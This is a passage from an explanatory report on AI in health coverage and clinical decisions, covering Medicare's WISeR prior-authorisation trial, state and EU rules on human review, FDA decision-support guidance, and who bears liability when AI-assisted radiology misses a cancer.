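Appeals correct individual refusals, but they control an insurer's behaviour only if the insurer changes its first decisions as a result. At the rates above, 995 of the 1,200 refusals stand. An insurer that reverses nearly every refusal that is appealed either has much better information on appeal or applies a different standard. In both cases it could fix the first stage.

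### Medicare's trial of AI-assisted prior authorisation

Traditional Medicare seldom required prior authorisation until 1 January 2026, when CMS began a trial in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, is due to run until the end of 2031. Doctors in these states who want assurance that Medicare will pay for any of 13 services now need approval from the private technology company assigned to their state. The company may use AI to assess the request.

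Officials have a reasonable case for trying this. Traditional Medicare pays for each service, so doctors have a financial reason to provide more. The 13 services include spinal injections for pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds, all of which the administration considers prone to fraud or misuse. Kiowa County Press' *Medicare’s new AI experiment sparks alarm among doctors, lawmakers* cites an estimate that Medicare spent up to $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with little or no benefit. Refusing a useless procedure also spares the patient its risks. Common Dreams quotes CMS as saying the model combines AI with "human clinical review", and a clinician must review every refusal.

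The method of payment has drawn the most criticism. The companies receive a share of what Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim, whereas Medicare pays its usual contractors for the cost of their reviews. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained about 1,000 pages of records by suing CMS and found that low scores for speed and accuracy cut a company's payments by only 5% to 10%. *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports EFF's allegation that the companies' share of the savings can be as high as 20%.

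A company that earns 20% of the cost of the care it refuses would make $200,000 by refusing 1,000 requests for a $1,000 procedure. If patients appealed and won as often as they did when refused nursing facility care, the company would lose about $34,000 of that. The largest quality penalty would take about $17,000 more, leaving about $149,000. Approving all 1,000 requests would have earned it nothing. At these rates, appeals and quality scores would remove only about a quarter of what the company earns by refusing, though this does not show that any company refused care for money.

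#### The first months

Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March.

| Company and state | Problem that CMS raised | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of three | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most causes |
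| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems after a late start, and said clinical review was unaffected |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of denial | None in the released records |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline | None in the released records |

The missing letters caused delay and also made the right of appeal of little use in those cases, because a patient can't contest a decision that hasn't arrived or answer the reasons for it when the page is blank.

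EFF found one request that had waited 83 days. Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. Innovaccer, by contrast, told CMS about a month before the launch that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready. The human review rule did not prevent this, because it applies only to refusals, and patients do not appeal approvals.

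*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma who drives two and a half hours each way for a quarterly spinal injection. In February he arrived to find that he needed approval first, and he had to return about a month later. In an April survey, 16 hospitals in Washington State said that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. Hanson cautions that CMS's letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. The hospitals and doctors who complained also lose income when Medicare refuses to pay, but that does little to explain an 83-day wait.

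*Tech "Doctors" Coming Soon*, by The Blue Yankee, relays Washington Post reporting that in Texas about 62% of requests received approval at first and 84% had it after physicians reviewed the rest. If both percentages refer to the same requests, the physicians approved 22 of every 38 that the first step had held back. They were clearly not just accepting the first step's results, but that step also delayed many requests that a doctor then found acceptable. The final refusal rate of 16% is about twice the usual rate in Medicare Advantage, but that is less alarming given that CMS chose these services because it suspected misuse.

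The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in May that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. It also found that CMS should have submitted the document to Congress first. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. A House committee has approved a ban on funding the trial, but Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left it running and expires on 11 December. CMS has said it may add services, and a June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists cancer treatment and air ambulances among the possibilities. Even the promised three days could be too long for those services.

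### What the laws ask of the reviewer

Several American laws now require a person to take part in refusing care, but they differ in how much that person has to do. The table follows Crowell & Moring, except for the Georgia entry, which comes from PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026).

| Rule | What it demands | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 federal rule | AI is not the sole basis for refusing coverage | How much a person must add |
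| Maryland HB 820 and Nebraska LB 77 | Insurers do not refuse, delay or change care solely on an AI's determination | Whether agreeing with the AI is enough |
| California SB 1120 | A clinician leads an assessment of the individual patient | How thorough the assessment must be |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Clinical staff "individually review" each refusal, and medical directors use independent judgement | How anyone would prove independence |
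| Indiana HB 1271 | A person reviews the medical record before the insurer cuts a payment on grounds of medical necessity | How closely the person reads it |
| Georgia SB 444, from January 2027 | A qualified person completes a review involving a clinical peer, whose judgement AI cannot supersede | Whether the patient learns that AI took part |

The word "solely" makes a control weak, because an insurer could argue that a medical director who approves a batch of refusals has made each one partly a human decision, even at 1.2 seconds apiece. Arizona's wording would rule out batch approval. Indiana's is the easiest to enforce, because an audit log can show whether anyone opened the patient's record. The record also gives the reviewer information that the claim form may lack. However, Indiana's rule applies only to reduced payments. Georgia expressly allows insurers to use AI in decisions but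 does not require them to disclose it, so patients there may not know to ask about the software when they appeal.

These requirements specify what a reviewer must do but not how well. An insurer could meet all of them without knowing how often its medical directors disagree with the software, or how often they are right when they do. Utah's draft law on clinical AI at least excludes reviewers who have no time to judge each output. A stronger rule would require insurers to publish the results of independent checks on a random sample of refusals, including unappealed ones. In Congress, the proposed Doctors Not AI Act (H.R. 10210) addresses the same subject but is not yet law.

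Insurers could also require approval for fewer treatments. Dozens signed a voluntary pledge in June 2025 to ease prior authorisation, and their trade group says they have since eliminated 6.5 million requests, or 11%. Sausser and Rayasam (2026) report in *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* that some insurers now say they won't carry out all of it. When reviewers nearly always approve a treatment, dropping the requirement is still the surest way to avoid wrongly refusing it.

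### Employer plans and the limits of a remedy

Many working Americans get health insurance through employer plans governed by the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), a 1974 federal law. The patients in the California case against Cigna belonged to several such plans, according to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed*. Many plans require members to appeal to the insurer before they can sue, so someone who gives up on the appeal may also lose the chance to go to court.

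ERISA limits what a patient who wins in court can recover. Suppose a plan wrongly refuses a $2,000 scan and a tumour grows for six months before anyone finds it. A patient who sues for the benefit can generally recover the $2,000 but no compensation for the harm from the delay. Apart from legal fees, a wrong refusal therefore costs the plan little more than approval would have, and most patients never sue.

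The act also overrides many state laws on employee benefit plans. States can regulate the insurance that an employer buys, but they have much less power over an employer that pays its workers' claims itself and hires a company such as Cigna only to process them. Two people in the same state with the same Cigna card may therefore have different rights to a human decision, depending on whether Cigna or the employer pays their claims.

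The law professor Jennifer Oliva, whose article Monahan reviews, proposes getting around this by regulating the software instead of the plan. States would treat a coverage algorithm somewhat like a high-risk medical device. Its supplier would have to validate it before sale, monitor it afterwards and disclose enough for patients to appeal. Patients could also sue. A product safety law applies to everyone who sells the product, so courts might not count it as a law about employee benefits. Oliva accepts that courts might disagree, but the scheme would then still cover most plans other than those of employers that pay claims themselves.

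Unlike the state laws on reviewers, Oliva's scheme would test whether the software is right. To run the test, a state would need past requests for which independent doctors had agreed on what was medically necessary. Those doctors may find it hard to agree, as the physicians who rated Penda's clinic notes did.

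## Legal duties and liability

Oliva's scheme would have American states test coverage software before anyone sells it. The European Union has passed a roughly similar law for high-risk AI, including medical AI, but has postponed most of the law's duties until the end of 2027 or later. For now, hospitals and insurers in Europe and the United States are mostly subject to older law.

### Older laws that already cover AI

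A hospital must take reasonable care in staffing its wards and in choosing and maintaining equipment, whether infusion pumps or language models. In PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can’t Outsource AI Accountability* (2026), the health lawyer Alaap Shah explains that laws on privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and contracts also apply to AI, even if they don't mention it. For example, a hospital may face a discrimination claim if a model gives different recommendations to different demographic groups.

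The same duties matter for chatbots that nobody formally deployed. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* describes how general-purpose tools drift into clinical use without certification as medical devices. A doctor may start by asking a chatbot to tidy a letter and later ask it for a drug dose. If a hospital knew about this and did nothing, arguing that it had never bought the chatbot would be a weak defence.

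Since 2018, Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An institution may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. If the decision uses health data, the institution needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

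The word "solely" weakens this right less than it weakens the American insurance laws that use it, because of a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By that reasoning, an insurer could not escape Article 22 just by having a doctor approve refusals in batches. A radiologist who reads a scan herself makes her own decision, so the article would rarely apply to her. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, partly to clarify when a contract makes an automated decision necessary.

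### What the EU AI Act asks of suppliers and hospitals

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its most detailed rules cover high-risk systems, and it divides duties between the supplier and the deployer. The table draws on the European Commission's *Article 14*, *Article 26* and *Article 86*, and on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

| Subject | Supplier's duty | Deployer's duty |
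|---|---|---|
| Oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice faults, override it and stop it safely | Assign overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Logs (Articles 12 and 26) | Build in automatic recording of events | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Monitoring (Article 26) | Receive reports of risks and serious incidents | Follow the instructions, watch how the system works, report risks and suspend a system it has reason to think dangerous |
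| Explanation (Article 86) | None | Explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision to an affected person who asks |

The oversight duties cover much of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. If the software behind the 80 orders counted as high-risk, its supplier would have to make sure doctors could understand its limits, including that it did not read nursing notes. The doctor's lack of time would be harder to fix. "Necessary support" could include enough time for each order, but the Act doesn't specify how much and lets hospitals organise their own resources. A supplier could state in its instructions how many orders one doctor can safely review in an hour, but a company that sells time-saving software has little reason to include such a limit.

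Article 14 also requires suppliers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Awareness is probably not enough, since the physicians in Qazi's first trial had taken a 20-hour course on AI and still did worse when the AI's advice was wrong. None of the articles in the table requires a hospital to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

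The logging rules have a similar gap. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough because many failures come from confused roles or poor oversight. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for medicine. A cancer that a radiologist overlooks may not cause symptoms for two years, and a hospital that kept logs for only six months would have deleted the relevant ones by then. Article 26 calls for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which for cancer detection should mean several years.

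#### Which date applies

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties in Articles 12, 14 and 26. There are two new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. In health, these include deciding who is eligible for public health services, pricing health insurance and sorting emergency patients by urgency.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices.

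Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that the political agreement behind the new regulation settled a dispute over whether the high-risk rules cover medical devices. The rules cover devices that need an independent assessment before sale, as most diagnostic software does. Some software for sorting emergency patients may fall into both groups, so its supplier would be wise to prepare for the earlier date. The Commission's guidelines on classification are due by August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

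Many systems will be exempt for longer. A supplier that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy scan-reading software in 2029 that never had to meet Article 14. This gives suppliers time, but it could discourage them from improving an old product.

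A duty to train staff has applied since February 2025, but the new regulation weakened it. Institutions must now support their staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they understand it well enough. *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) cites an EU-commissioned survey in which 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. The postponement gives the others time to prepare. Breaches of the high-risk duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

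The new regulation did not postpone Article 86, which applies from 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. However, its right to an explanation depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that decide this do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must be good enough for people to challenge a decision.

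The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only the uses in Annex III, so it excludes patients whose scans were processed by software that is high-risk only as a medical device. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them has the same limit. The GDPR gives a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and AlgoSoc notes that Article 86 applies only where that right does not. If a radiologist also looked at the scan, the patient would probably have neither right and would have to rely on national law about medical records.

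### American rules for federal agencies and decision support

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which directs federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact AI". According to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, AI is presumed to be high-impact under the memo if it affects diagnosis or treatment, the medically relevant functions of devices, the allocation of care under public insurance, or the control of health insurance costs.

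An agency that uses high-impact AI has to test the system before deployment, assess its impact, train its overseers and offer affected people a remedy or appeal. According to National Law Review, agencies must also stop or pause high-impact AI that does not comply, and publish any waivers and the reasons for them. The one-year deadline for adopting these practices passed in April 2026.

The memo binds government agencies, not private hospitals or insurers. A private hospital therefore does not have to offer the appeal over high-impact AI that a veterans' hospital must offer, even if both use the same software. The companies in Medicare's WISeR trial assess requests on the government's behalf, so their software seems to be high-impact. The memo is also easy to change, since it is one administration's instruction and replaced a 2024 memo from the previous administration.

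#### When a doctor can check the reasoning

The FDA regulates medical devices, and some software that advises clinicians is legally not a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's final guidance on where the line falls. The FDA first issued the new version on 6 January and replaced it on 29 January. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the text, which is not binding. Software for health professionals falls outside device regulation only if it meets four conditions:

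- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results or guidelines.
- It supports or recommends a decision without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that he or she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

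Software that reads X-rays is regulated as a device however well its output is explained. Software that suggests an antibiotic from a patient's symptoms and history may avoid regulation if it gives the doctor enough information. According to National Law Review, this includes plain descriptions of the data, method, validation and limitations, and the relevant details of the patient's case.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that, in the FDA's view, a professional may not be able to review the basis of a recommendation when the decision is time-critical. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against some software that estimates the risk of future heart problems, but it does regulate software that predicts heart problems in the next 24 hours. A sepsis alert would presumably count as time-critical. Covington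 notes that the FDA has not defined the term, so a warning that a patient may get worse within three days is harder to classify.

The fourth condition in effect replaces the regulator's check with the doctor's. That makes sense for a simple calculation that a doctor can redo. It is risky for longer advice, because the software only has to enable a review, and doctors may not carry one out. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, doctors could read every patient's message and still missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. A supplier may also avoid FDA review by adding an explanation that mainly makes a wrong answer more convincing.

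### Who pays for a missed cancer

Regulators can fine a company or stop it from selling a product, but a harmed patient usually has to claim compensation under other laws. Suppose a 61-year-old man with a cough has a chest X-ray. The software marks nothing, and the radiologist agrees and reports the image as clear. Fourteen months later he has lung cancer that has spread, and the old X-ray shows a faint shadow partly behind a rib. His losses come to $1 million.

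#### The radiologist

To win a negligence claim against the radiologist, the man has to show that a reasonably competent radiologist would have reported the shadow and that the delay harmed him. The software's negative result does not settle the first point. She was probably negligent if most radiologists would have seen the shadow, and probably not if few would have.

Her case also depends on what the software was for. Suppliers sell many detection tools as aids for a radiologist who still examines the whole image. If she looked less carefully because the software had marked nothing, she used it in a way its instructions did not support. She would have a better defence if the hospital had told her she could rely on negative results.

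The harm from the delay can be just as hard to prove. Suppose the man's chance of a cure was 45% at the time of the X-ray and 20% when doctors found the cancer. An English court would generally award nothing for the lost cure, because he probably would not have been cured anyway. The House of Lords took this approach in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), where a delay cut a man's chance from 42% to 25%. Many American states compensate for the lost chance itself, which in the X-ray example would mean 25% of $1 million, or $250,000. If the chance had fallen from 60% to 20%, the man could generally claim the full $1 million in either country, because he probably would have been cured without the delay.

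#### The hospital

A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence. In England's National Health Service, hospital trusts cover their employed doctors through a state-run scheme. Many American radiologists work for separate companies, so to hold the hospital liable, the man may have to show that it presented the radiologist as its own.

The hospital itself may also have been negligent. Suppose it had installed a new X-ray machine two months earlier, the software missed more tumours on the new images, and nobody checked. The man could then argue that a careful hospital would have tested the software with the new machine. Once the AI Act's monitoring duties apply, a European court may treat a breach of them as evidence of negligence. A US court could use voluntary guidance, such as the Joint Commission's, in a similar way.

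#### The supplier

Product liability usually depends on whether the product was defective, and one missed tumour does not show that it was. If the supplier says the software finds 92% of tumours of this size, everyone should expect it to miss 8%. The man needs evidence that the software found fewer than 92%, or that the supplier hid a weakness.

Suppose the hospital's records show that the software missed 30% of such tumours on images from the new machine. Even then, a sound version might have missed this one. If *m* is the actual miss rate and *s* the rate for a sound product, and the faulty version misses everything that the sound one would, then

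chance that the defect caused this miss = (*m* − *s*) / *m*

Here the result is (30 − 8) / 30, or 73%, which is enough for a court that requires a claim to be more likely true than not. If the software had missed 15% of the tumours, the result would be 47% and the claim might fail, even though the software missed almost twice as many tumours as promised. The man can't do this calculation without the hospital's monitoring data. If the hospital never collected any, both he and the hospital will find it harder to recover money from the supplier.

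The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024) will help patients with several of these problems. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that suppliers put on the market after that date.

- It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The patient has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but not that the supplier was careless.
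- If the patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence. If the supplier refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- The court can also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that it is likely.
- A supplier can't reduce what it owes the patient by pointing out that someone else, such as the radiologist, also made a mistake.
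- The right to claim normally expires after ten years, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear. It could therefore outlast the AI Act's minimum period for logs by decades.

Software already on the market stays under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software, leaving its status in dispute. A substantial update after 9 December may bring an older system under the new rules. The new directive does not cover negligence by doctors or hospitals. The Commission proposed another directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI but withdrew it in 2025, so negligence claims remain under national law.

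American patients have a harder time suing the supplier. Courts there have often hesitated to treat software as a product, and a supplier can usually meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor. Mello and Neel Guha reviewed American court decisions on injuries involving software for *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024). They expect patients to struggle with claims of defective design because patients generally have to identify a better design that the supplier could have used, which few could do for a model with millions of parameters.

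#### The contract

The hospital and the supplier may have agreed in advance who bears such losses. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's loss, and a liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other. Suppose a court finds the radiologist and hospital 60% responsible and the supplier 40%. The table shows who ends up paying the $1 million under different contracts, assuming the hospital covers the radiologist's share and the courts enforce the terms.

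| Contract term | Hospital pays | Supplier pays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about liability | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| The hospital pays the man in full and can recover at most one year's fee of $60,000 | $940,000 | $60,000 |
| The hospital indemnifies the supplier for all claims from clinical use | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| The supplier indemnifies the hospital for any claim to which a software fault contributed | $0 | $1,000,000 |

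The man did not sign the contract, so it does not stop him from suing the supplier. The new EU directive also bars suppliers from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person. Hospitals and suppliers can still largely divide the cost between themselves afterwards. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to bargain over these terms before they buy. A hospital should also ask its insurer whether its policy excludes losses it took on only by contract, as some policies do. With such an exclusion, the hospital would have to pay the supplier's $400,000 in the third row from its own budget.

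### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

In the United States, a jury may decide whether a radiologist was negligent. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They varied what the AI had found.

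| What the participants read | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it and the radiologist did not | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The man's case matches the middle row. The AI's agreement gave radiologists no clear protection, since the differences between the first two rows were small enough to be due to chance. Participants judged radiologists who disagreed with the AI considerably more harshly. They tended to be more lenient when they also learned how often the AI was wrong, so a hospital with good monitoring data may be better able to defend its staff.

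In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, an earlier experiment on treatment decisions, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) told 2,000 American adults about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice and whose patient then came to harm. Participants judged doctors less harshly for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. Rejecting advice to depart from standard care did not similarly lead participants to judge doctors less harshly.

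Both results give an unsure doctor a reason to go along with the AI, especially when it flags a problem. That may be good for patients when the AI is usually right, but it also encourages unnecessary biopsies and makes the doctor's check less independent. Having the doctor read the scan before seeing the AI's result may reduce the problem. In a later experiment by Bernstein's group, participants judged a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. About three-quarters sided with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with just over half if she had read it both before and after. Reading first takes more time, but it may protect the doctor in court even where it does not improve accuracy.

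The participants in these experiments read short summaries on their own, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case. Most malpractice claims also end without a trial, and in many countries judges rather than juries decide malpractice cases. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people react to a doctor who overrules AI than of how often such a doctor would lose a malpractice case.

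### Who could have prevented the error

For *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) spoke to 40 clinicians, administrators and developers at one English hospital trust. The clinicians felt ultimately liable for patients' outcomes even when they relied on AI. The trust would normally pay any compensation, but a doctor can still face investigation by the professional regulator and lose her reputation.

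Two American physicians, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, make the best case for keeping responsibility with clinicians. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (McDaniels, 2026) summarises their commentary. They argue that choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept, and that a clinician who will answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". They add that the clinician's accountability helps only if the clinician still reasons about the decision.

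This argument is convincing for treatment choices, where the doctor knows things about the patient that the software does not. It is weaker for a tumour missed on an X-ray, because the radiologist already wanted to find it, and the threat of a lawsuit can't make a tired person see a faint shadow. Who could have prevented the error depends on why it happened.

| Why the cancer was missed | Who could most easily have prevented it |
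|---|---|
| The shadow was obvious and the radiologist had enough time | The radiologist |
| She had twice as many images as she could read properly | The hospital |
| The software did badly with the new machine, and a simple audit would have shown it | The hospital, by testing; the supplier, by repairing the software |
| The supplier knew of the weakness and left it out of the instructions | The supplier |
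| Hardly anyone could have seen the shadow | Nobody |

In the last row, the man would probably get nothing from any of them. New Zealand and the Nordic countries compensate many treatment injuries without proof of negligence. This helps some patients who could not win a lawsuit, but the schemes don't cover every missed diagnosis.

Who pays for missed cancers affects who has a financial reason to prevent them. Suppose the poor match between the software and the new machine causes six extra missed cancers a year. If one in ten leads to a payment, and payments average $500,000, the expected cost is $300,000 a year. An audit that would catch the problem costs $40,000. If the hospital pays the claims, it has a strong financial reason to run the audit. If the radiologists' own insurers pay, the hospital would spend $40,000 and save nothing, while the radiologists have neither the data nor the authority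 to run the audit. A supplier with a full indemnity also has no direct financial reason to test its software on the new machine, although it may care about its reputation.

This favours making the hospital pay the patient first and letting it recover a share from the supplier if the software was at fault. The hospital sets the workload, sees results across many patients and negotiates the contract. The radiologist would still answer to her employer and her professional regulator for mistakes she had a fair chance to avoid. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose a similar shift.

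There are reasonable objections to holding hospitals liable. A small hospital may have less bargaining power than a large supplier and no staff who can audit software. Doctors might take less care if they never faced a claim, although insurance already shields most of them from paying. And if hospitals had to pay automatically for cancers that AI missed, but only for negligent misses by unaided radiologists, they might reject software that finds more cancers overall. The same standard should therefore apply to missed cancers whether or not AI was used.

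Liability would also leave many useful precautions unfunded, whoever pays. In the example, nine in ten harmed patients never receive a payment. If each suffers losses of $500,000, the six missed cancers cause $3 million of harm a year but cost the hospital only $300,000. A $500,000 audit would be well worth it for the patients but would lose the hospital money, so the hospital would probably run it only if a regulator required it. For hospitals in the EU that use AI medical devices, the AI Act's duty to monitor does not begin until August 2028.
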